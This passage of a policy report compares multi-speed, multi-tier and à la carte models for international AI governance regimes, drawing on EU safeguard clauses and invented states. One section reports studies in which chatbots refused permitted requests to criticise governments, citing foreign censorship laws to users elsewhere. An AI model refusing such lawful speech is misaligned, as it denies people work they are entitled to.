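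The ratings are also rough. Differentiation hardly appeared in government programmes or major speeches, so the ratings rest mainly on remarks in parliament, and Telle and colleagues warn that governments may not have had clear or stable views. Each rating covers 15 years and several governments. The published ratings omit Denmark, the only remaining member with chosen opt-outs from both the euro and Schengen, although it would have been the best test of whether chosen exclusion feels different.

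### New members on probation

In 2026 EU governments began to discuss admitting countries with reduced rights. In June the Netherlands drafted an informal paper, supported by Belgium, Luxembourg, Germany and France, according to NL Times' *Dutch-led proposal urges phased EU benefits and longer transitions for new members* (2026). The five governments suggested giving new members farm subsidies and the free movement of workers more slowly than before, on timetables that differ by country, because Ukraine's entry would affect the EU far more than Montenegro's. They also wanted to prevent a repeat of Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government eroded the rule of law after the country joined.

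One idea was to restrict new members' votes for a transitional period on subjects that require unanimity, such as enlargement, foreign policy and the long-term budget. Alfapress' *EU prepares for enlargement, analysis by REL*, a reprint of a Radio Free Europe report, quotes the passage. The restriction would apply where a small country's vote is worth most. When the Council decides by qualified majority, Montenegro's 600,000 or so people add almost nothing to the 65 per cent of the EU's population that a majority must represent. Only under unanimity would Montenegro be fully equal as a member, because its "no" would count as much as Germany's.

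Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, proposed making Ukraine an "associate member" of the EU. Ukraine would receive some benefits of membership before full entry, as a reward for progress towards it, according to Європейська правда's *Мерц у Бундестазі захистив свою ідею про “асоційоване членство” в ЄС* (2026).

In October the European Commission proposed stronger safeguard clauses. CEP's *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (2026) describes these as provisions that let the EU take corrective measures if a new member breaks its commitments within a set period after joining. Earlier clauses applied for three years, according to the Italian institute CeSPI. Euronews' *EU hopefuls fear new safeguard plans could create second-class members* (2026) reports that the new ones would apply for 15 years, and that candidate countries fear the plan could create second-class members and be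 used for political pressure. In the most serious cases, the EU could suspend a new member's votes in the Council, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026). The plan is not legally binding. Member states began discussing the clauses in late October, with Montenegro as the urgent case (The New Union Post's *EU members discuss safeguard clauses for new accessions*, 2026).

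Marta Kos, the commissioner for enlargement, has said that there will be no first- and second-class countries. Eunews reports that she expects new members that fulfil their responsibilities not to notice the guarantees. This is a fair answer for a clause that applies only after a violation, but not for the five governments' voting restriction, which would apply to a new member however well it behaved.

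Even the conditional clause treats members differently. If Montenegro and an older member both took control of their courts, only Montenegro could lose its vote under the clause. The EU treaties allow any member's votes to be suspended, but all the other governments must first agree that the breach is serious and persistent, and they never agreed on that for Hungary. In a discussion with Müller, Plottka and colleagues in *The European Policy Quartet* (2026), Sophie Pornschlegel of Maastricht University called such double standards unfair and said that existing members were shifting responsibility for reform onto the candidates.

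The theory of domination partly supports the candidates' fear. A power to suspend votes can influence a government even if nobody uses it, because ministers may avoid quarrels with the countries that would decide. How much this matters depends on who decides and on what evidence. A court that had to find a specific violation would leave far less room for pressure than a vote among governments. A fixed end date also helps and makes the plan multi-speed in terms of status, but progress would be slow. If Montenegro joined in 2028, as it hopes, its probation would last until 2043.

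### Two entry rules for AI bodies

The safeguard debate starts from the problem that a member can pass an entry test of values and later stop meeting it. Hungary passed the EU's test in 2004, and its government later changed course. European Western Balkans' *Safeguards against backsliding* (2026) reports that Kos drew the lesson in February 2026 that safeguards should still work "5, 10, 20 years down the line". AI bodies are mostly at an earlier stage and differ on whether to have an entry test at all.

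A values gate is a rule that admits only states that already profess certain values, such as human rights and democracy. A group of mostly wealthy countries launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. It has a values gate, since its founders based it on human rights and shared democratic values. Other bodies admit any sovereign state.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the two approaches. The team, based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, coded 15 prominent AI instruments and institutions from public documents. They recorded who may join and how much weight each text gives to several families of principles, scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. An index then combines five of these scores:

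orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index runs from −2, for a text wholly about rights and safety, to +3.

| Entry rule | Instruments and scores |
|---|---|
| Values gate | Global Partnership on AI (−1), network of AI safety institutes (−1), G7 Hiroshima process (−1.5), Council of Europe convention (−1.5) |
| Open to all states | World AI Cooperation Organization as proposed (+2), China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (+1.5), UNESCO recommendation (+1), UN dialogue and scientific panel (0) |
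| Regional, by capability, or a club | BRICS statement (+2), African Union strategy (+1.5), ASEAN guide (0), Seoul declaration (−0.5), Bletchley declaration (−1), OECD principles (−1), EU AI Act (−2) |

The values-gated bodies average −1.25 and the open ones about +1.1. Guey and colleagues see two theories of what an AI body is for. In one, the body builds a community of like-minded states and accepts a small membership, while in the other it accepts vaguer common values to get a large membership.

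The pattern holds in this sample, but it rests on four cases of each kind, out of more than a hundred AI governance bodies. China sponsored two of the four open cases, and without those two the open average falls to +0.5. Guey and colleagues chose the cases to represent four political blocs, which made a contrast between blocs likely. Openness is also part of the index, and a body that admits everyone will probably praise openness in its texts, so some of the link between entry rule and score may be built in. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score the cases differently and that nobody has yet tested whether independent coders would agree.

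The rest of the table suggests that the scores reflect the founders' politics, which predict them at least as well as the entry rule does. The EU AI Act, the OECD principles and the Bletchley declaration lean towards rights and safety without a values gate, while the BRICS statement, from a group of large emerging economies, leans the other way without being open to all. A regime that dropped its values gate might therefore still lean towards rights.

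### What became of the Shanghai organisation

Guey and colleagues coded the World AI Cooperation Organization from China's proposal, before the organization existed. They stated three expectations for others to check: its members would mostly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, it would set no political condition for entry, and it would overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI.

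The signing on 16 July 2026 largely matched the prediction about members. According to Stan, the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Brazil and Serbia had already joined the Global Partnership, so the two memberships overlap slightly. Serbia is also a candidate for EU membership, which would eventually bind it to the AI Act, so a government can evidently seek membership on both sides of the divide.

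There is less evidence on entry conditions. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, lists aims such as AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" and mentions no political test. The founding agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter, which include encouraging respect for human rights, but a state doesn't have to show a good human rights record before it signs.

The organisation is open to all states but does not yet cover more of them than its gated rivals. Its 29 founders are about 15 per cent of the UN's members. The Council of Europe's AI convention has 21 signatories, but one is the EU, so together they cover 47 states. The organisation covers more people, since China alone has a larger population than those 47 states combined. Guey and colleagues had given the proposed organisation the maximum score for breadth because any state could join, but that score does not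 measure how many will.

It is also unclear what a member gets. The day after the signing, Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years and help with AI weather warnings in 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The training places are for developing countries in general, so a government need not join to benefit. On the announced terms, members get founder status and presumably a say in what the organisation becomes, but they have few visible obligations or exclusive benefits.

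### Members who do not share the values

A government can profess a value, believe in it, or simply behave as it requires. A values gate can test what governments profess, and perhaps how they have behaved, but professing the same value is weak evidence of agreement. A survey of 84 AI ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin and others, cited by Guey and colleagues, found that apparent agreement on a few principles concealed wide disagreement about what they meant.

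Some commitments work even if a member doesn't believe in them. Suppose Dunmore's government sees nothing wrong with social scoring but accepts a ban because membership gives it test results it needs. As long as someone checks that it complies, people in Dunmore have the same protection as people in Arvia, so excluding Dunmore for insincerity would protect nobody.

The difficulty comes when members have to interpret a rule. If a ministry in Dunmore starts refusing train tickets to people with a low "reliability rating" and calls this fraud prevention, the members must decide whether it is social scoring. If the decision must be unanimous, Dunmore can block a ruling against itself. If a three-quarters majority is enough, the other three of the four members can overrule it. But if a fifth state that shares Dunmore's view joins, those three make up only 60 per cent and can no longer do so. How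 many unconvinced members a regime can absorb therefore depends on its voting rule and on how precise its commitments are, since vague ones leave more to interpret.

Supporters of entry requirements also argue that membership confers standing, which better enforcement wouldn't change. A government that jails its critics can cite its seat in a human rights regime as proof that it respects those rights, and expelling it later is usually harder than refusing it at the start. But exclusion removes whatever influence the regime had over that government and may send it to a rival body with weaker requirements. The people that government rules also lose promises they could have cited against it.

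A regime of values can admit states that do not share those values if it requires specific conduct, has someone other than the state check that conduct, and gives no member a veto over its own case. A regime whose commitments are mostly broad principles has more reason to screen states for shared values before admitting them, since it has little else to rely on. Both kinds of regime must keep checking compliance after admission. A rule suspending any member's vote on a commitment while that member is in breach of it would have covered Hungary as well as Montenegro, without putting any member on probation.

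## Which model suits a shared regime of AI values

The three models suit different reasons for disagreement. Multi-speed participation gives extra time to states that want to comply but lack the means. Multi-tier participation, with its lasting core, suits states that want to go further than the rest. À la carte participation lets states choose freely, which makes sense where they want different things for good reasons. Any long list of AI values will include rules that states resist for each of these reasons, so no single model suits the whole list.

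### The case for each model

The case for a multi-speed regime has three premises: some AI values are universal, the states that don't yet protect them lack capacity rather than will, and those states can build the capacity within a set time. If all three are true, every state should accept the same commitments, and only the deadlines should differ.

Claims that values are universal often rest on official documents, which are better evidence of shared concerns than of shared commitments. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, found the same ten priorities in 327 documents from APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20, but these are broad subjects, such as the digital economy and gender equality. Universal agreement is more plausible on preventing outcomes that every government fears, such as terrorists using a model to make a virus, and on modest duties, such as telling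 people they are talking to a machine.

The claim about capacity has better support. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Most had set up institutions for AI governance, but fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Public records can't show whether a government without a reporting system was unable to build one or preferred not to. Even latecomers with capacity and goodwill will catch up only if insiders don't add rules faster than latecomers can adopt them. The case for multi-speed participation is therefore strong for duties that need trained people and equipment, but weak for bans on what governments themselves do.

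Supporters of a multi-tier regime claim that only like-minded states can write demanding rules. They argue that other states would water the rules down or never agree, so the willing should go first and let their rules spread. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues give the main reason in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings Institution, 2025): governments treat AI as a matter of national security and economic rivalry, so allies can cooperate more deeply than larger groups, which have less common ground.

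The G7 seems to bear this out. It agreed its Hiroshima code within a year of ChatGPT's release, and 49 governments outside the G7 later joined a group that supports the code. But the code is voluntary, so the example shows that like-minded states can act quickly and attract others, not that they would write rules that cost their own companies a lot.

The same Brookings paper contains a counterexample in military AI, where Kerry and colleagues argue that any guardrails have to begin with the United States and China because no broader agreement is possible without them. The two are rivals, but rivals have agreed to demanding rules before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and to admit each other's inspectors. A core that limits dangerous AI should therefore consist of the states that can build it, whether or not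 they are like-minded. Shared values matter more for a core that protects rights, because its members must agree on what the rights mean.

À la carte participation is most attractive if disagreement about values is both deep and reasonable, and if governments represent their people. Disagreement is clearly deep on some subjects. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) selects 55 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, on which answers vary strongly between cultures.

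Some of this disagreement is also reasonable. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who think carefully and freely will still reach different moral views. Germany punishes Holocaust denial and the United States protects it as free speech, and each country can defend its position. But Rawls was writing about people who are free to argue, so we can't infer from a law against criticising Thailand's king what Thais would choose after an open debate.

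The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, points out in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that the UN Human Rights Committee considers laws penalising criticism of the government incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Thailand, Cambodia and Türkiye have all ratified that covenant, so other states can object to such laws by holding them to their own commitment, not simply by appealing to a foreign value. The case for free choice is convincing when free societies disagree with each other, but much less so when a government is protecting itself from its citizens.

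### Proposals that mix the models

Three recent proposals combine the models in different ways. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher (2026) proposes that states agree on binding global rules for extreme risks and little else. Kerry and colleagues propose linking many separate forums. Turobov and colleagues, of the Bennett School at Cambridge, propose letting states keep different rules as long as the rules have the same effect.

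| Proposal | Part | Model it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Stauffacher | Binding limits on extreme risks | A floor for every state |
| | Shared testing methods, incident formats and documentation | À la carte |
| | Rules on content, data and everyday uses | Outside the regime |
| Kerry and colleagues | Small groups whose rules spread outwards | Multi-tier |
| | Different forums for different subjects | Variable geometry |
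| Turobov and colleagues | Results that every system should achieve | A floor |
| | Each state's own way of achieving them | À la carte |

None of these proposals is built around dates by which latecomers must catch up, although multi-speed has the best record in the EU.

Stauffacher calls the binding layer a "core", but in this report's terms it is a floor, because every state would accept it. It covers loss of human control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. It applies only to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations and have also shown abilities well beyond those of earlier models. This computing threshold is 10 to 100 times the one at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk.

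The precedent is banking, where governments agreed after the 2008 financial crisis on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left the rest of banking to national regulators. Stauffacher thinks AI rules can be equally narrow, which would make them easier for rivals to accept. The analogy supports narrow rules better than binding ones, because the Basel Committee's banking standards have no legal force of their own. They work because national regulators write them into law.

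Most countries have no advanced AI developers to restrain, so the floor alone would offer them safety but no technology. Stauffacher cites a 2024 UN report which found that 118 countries took part in none of the main AI governance initiatives. He would therefore add a promise of access to AI, as part of a package deal between states that have the technology and states that want it. Richer countries would help others adapt open models to local languages and needs, fund regional computing centres, and support open models such as Switzerland's Apertus as public goods.

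The model for this bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Many developing countries think they got too little help, so Stauffacher wants AI access to come early and with funding. The treaty is also multi-tier, because it let five states keep their weapons. An AI version would avoid separate tiers only if its limits applied to American and Chinese laboratories as strictly as to newcomers, which is what Stauffacher intends.

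The promise of access could also conflict with the limits on risk. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Sharing open models is compatible with the floor only while those models are too weak to be dangerous, and better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a dangerous one. Stauffacher recognises this problem with fixed thresholds and would have the UN's scientific panel review them regularly.

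A more serious gap, for a regime of values, is that the plan lets each government decide how AI is used in its own country, including police use of facial recognition and social scoring. The plan would protect people from dangerous models built abroad but not from their own government's use of AI.

Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, proposes a "level zero" treaty on catastrophic risk that would deliberately leave out human rights, with optional protocols to follow. This is à la carte participation above a shared floor. Bayer argues that bodies that avoid discussing values, such as engineering standards organisations, cooperate more successfully. But they may succeed partly because their questions are easier, since two governments that disagree about free speech can still agree on the format of a data file.

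Kerry and colleagues consider a single world body for AI premature, and they value duplication. If one forum stalls, another can continue, and several forums can try different methods at once. Duplication works well for research and testing, where two institutes that examine the same model may catch more faults than one. It works less well for a limit that every developer has to obey, because adding forums doesn't help if the same developer is outside all of them.

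The Bennett School's proposal deals with states whose rules already differ. On algorithmic bias, for example, APEC recommends trying rules out in supervised experiments, while ASEAN asks organisations to build in safeguards before they use a system. In a 2026 essay, Turbov (the same researcher, under another spelling) argues that governments should stop demanding identical rules and ask whether a partner's rules give equivalent protection. The United Nations University essay on AI arbitrage suggests a similar principle for products, under which every participating country would accept a certificate that a system meets core safety standards.

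Equivalent protection is a sound test, but Turobov and colleagues don't apply it consistently. APEC and the G20 favour the free movement of data across borders, while the African Union and ASEAN favour local control. Turobov and colleagues admit that nobody could merge these approaches into one framework, yet call them equivalent because each solves its members' own problem. By that standard, censorship and a free press would be equivalent, since each solves a problem for some government. The comparison has to start from the person the rule is supposed to protect.

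Someone also has to compare the rules. The European Commission already does this for personal data, which companies may send freely to any country whose protection it judges essentially equivalent to the EU's. The EU's Court of Justice struck down such decisions for the United States in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance law. Without a similar judge, governments would probably favour their friends over their rivals when deciding whose rules to recognise.

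### One AI model in every tier

An exemption from an EU rule usually applies only within the exempt country. Denmark's opt-outs on policing change what Danish police may do and don't affect police in Spain. But people in every tier of a regime may use the same AI model, so its developer must choose between making the model behave the same way for everybody and making regional versions.

The choice is easier for some rules than for others. A developer can show a label or apply a filter only to users in one country, because these are added to the finished model. A dangerous ability comes from training and is present wherever people use the model, even if safeguards block most attempts to use it.

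OpenAI combines the two approaches. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum but runs on a global model. Some limits apply everywhere, such as a ban on helping with weapons of mass destruction or mass surveillance. In OpenAI's own products, localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a country's law requires ChatGPT to omit something, OpenAI promises to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

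This is à la carte participation above a floor, except that a company set the floor and can change it. OpenAI seems uneasy about having so much influence. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that training models to judge instructions by OpenAI's own idea of what is good for society would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

A single set of rules doesn't guarantee uniform behaviour. Anthropic trains Claude on one constitution, a document that sets out the values Claude should express. *Claude's values across models and languages*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, analysed about 310,000 conversations in 20 languages, allowing for what users asked and which values they expressed. Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian,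 might come away with different impressions of how good it is. Anthropic did not choose these differences and isn't sure how many of them are desirable.

Such accidental variety is a poor substitute for respecting local values. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's moral judgments in several languages with surveys of the public. The model's answers varied between languages, but not in a way that preserved the real moral differences between countries.

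Restrictions can also spread beyond the countries that impose them. Using an Australian internet address, the Oversight Board asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14 per cent of the requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 per cent of those about countries that restrict it. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the permissive group included Chile, Japan and the United States, and the restrictive group included China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, although the request came from Australia.

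The Board used only a few prompts and could not establish the cause. Developers may have been cautious about legal risk, or the models may have absorbed a pattern from their training data. *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, supports the second explanation. It found that models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports this pattern across 37 countries. The result is a correlation, but the *Nature* study also found Chinese state media in the data developers use for training. It found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

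These findings weaken the argument that a state's choice about speech affects only its own residents. They also show a risk of giving everyone the same version of a chatbot. Suppose Arvia requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines, and Dunmore forbids them to criticise its president. A developer that wanted one version to be legal in both states would have to follow both rules. This would usefully tell people in Dunmore when they were talking to a machine, but it would also deny people in Arvia the ordinary freedom to hear a chatbot criticise Dunmore's president.

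### How far the EU evidence carries over

The EU's exemptions depend on strong common institutions. The Court of Justice decides how far an exemption extends, the Commission checks whether members meet their obligations, and the common budget helps poorer members catch up. When a new member's temporary exemption ends, the rule applies automatically, and people can often rely on it in their national courts. This is probably a major reason most exemptions for new members ended on time.

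An AI treaty could copy the automatic end date on the EU's temporary exemptions, but most AI bodies have no court, large budget or executive to enforce it. According to the United Nations University essay, international institutions in AI get their influence from coordination and legitimacy, not enforcement. So although the EU's record on temporary exemptions is the best evidence for the multi-speed model, it is also the evidence that applies least well to AI.

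Findings about incentives transfer more easily to a regime of AI values. Kölliker's theory that outsiders join when insiders can withhold the benefits doesn't depend on the EU's Court of Justice, and neither does the calculation a state makes when others threaten to go ahead without it.

The Council of Europe is a partial exception to the lack of courts. Its human rights court can hear complaints about AI under the European Convention on Human Rights, though it does not enforce the new AI convention. In 2023 it ruled that Russia had violated the rights of a peaceful protester whom the Moscow police had apparently tracked down with facial recognition. By then the Council had expelled Russia, which had stopped complying with the court's rulings. A court can settle what a commitment means, but its rulings change little if the government faces no further penalty for ignoring them.

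Bayer concludes that international bodies can compel cooperation only if they control a bottleneck, as the International Monetary Fund does with loans and ICANN does with the internet's system of names. For AI, Bayer proposes creating an artificial bottleneck by licensing the most powerful APIs, which connect models to other software. That could help with commercial services, but a group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers could avoid it. Test results, computing power and market access are more practical levers. An AI regime without a court should release these benefits in stages as a state complies, rather than in return for a promise.

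### Four commitments worked through

Suppose the four invented states negotiate an agreement in 2027 that limits dangerous capabilities, requires disclosure, prohibits one use of AI and sets a rule on contested speech. Dunmore has the weakest regulators and the most authoritarian government.

| Commitment | Model | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| No release of models that give amateurs serious help in making biological weapons | A floor, with multi-speed testing duties | All four from 2028; Corland and Dunmore open their own testing centres by 2032 |
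| People must know when they are dealing with an AI system | Multi-speed | Arvia and Belmar from 2028, Corland and Dunmore by 2031 |
| No social scoring by governments | Multi-tier | Arvia, Belmar and Corland |
| What chatbots may say about politics and religion | À la carte | Each state decides for users on its territory |

The limit on dangerous capabilities has to bind every state from the start, because a single release anywhere could harm people everywhere. None of the three models suits it, since each allows some states to stay outside, at least for a while. Only the duty to run a testing centre can wait, and until 2032 Arvia's experts can test AI models for Corland and Dunmore. The best objection is that a rule that needs every state gives each one a veto, including any state that hosts a leading developer. If Dunmore hosted one and refused to sign, the others would have to offer it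 something it wanted more than staying out, and the offer might fail.

A disclosure duty suits multi-speed participation because few governments object to it in principle and the end point is easy to state. States could choose their own wording, as the Bennett School suggests, as long as users understand it. A large developer that already labels its chatbot in Arvia doesn't need three extra years to add a label elsewhere, so the duty should apply to such companies everywhere from the first day. Dunmore still needs the time to train inspectors and to reach smaller local companies.

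The ban on social scoring would be weak if Dunmore helped to write it, since Dunmore's government wants to keep scoring its citizens. The other three states can agree on a strict definition, set up a joint panel to interpret it, and let Dunmore join if it accepts the panel's rulings. A serious objection is that the people who most need the ban live in the one state that rejects it. The three states could reduce the harm by forbidding their companies to sell scoring systems to any government, but Dunmore might build its own. A broader ban with vaguer wording would probably do even less for Dunmore's citizens, because their government could sign it and keep scoring them.

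Political and religious speech suits à la carte participation because even democracies disagree about its limits, and a common rule would either require very little or keep some states from joining. Two conditions should apply to every state, whatever rules it chooses. Its restrictions must not affect users elsewhere, and developers must tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer. The second condition might appeal to governments that agree on little else. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) regards the fear of such secret training as speculative but the censorship found by the Oversight Board as real. A duty to notify users would help with both.

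Critics could fairly object that this arrangement gives a censor a respectable place in the regime. Dunmore's citizens would learn that a chatbot was withholding something, but not what. A rule protecting criticism of governments would be better for them if Dunmore obeyed it, but Dunmore would more likely refuse to sign. If the four commitments formed a single package, that refusal would also leave Dunmore outside the limit on dangerous capabilities, making people in all four states less safe. So the states should link the limit to access to technology and keep it separate from the rules on speech and social scoring, even though this gives up a way to pressure Dunmore.
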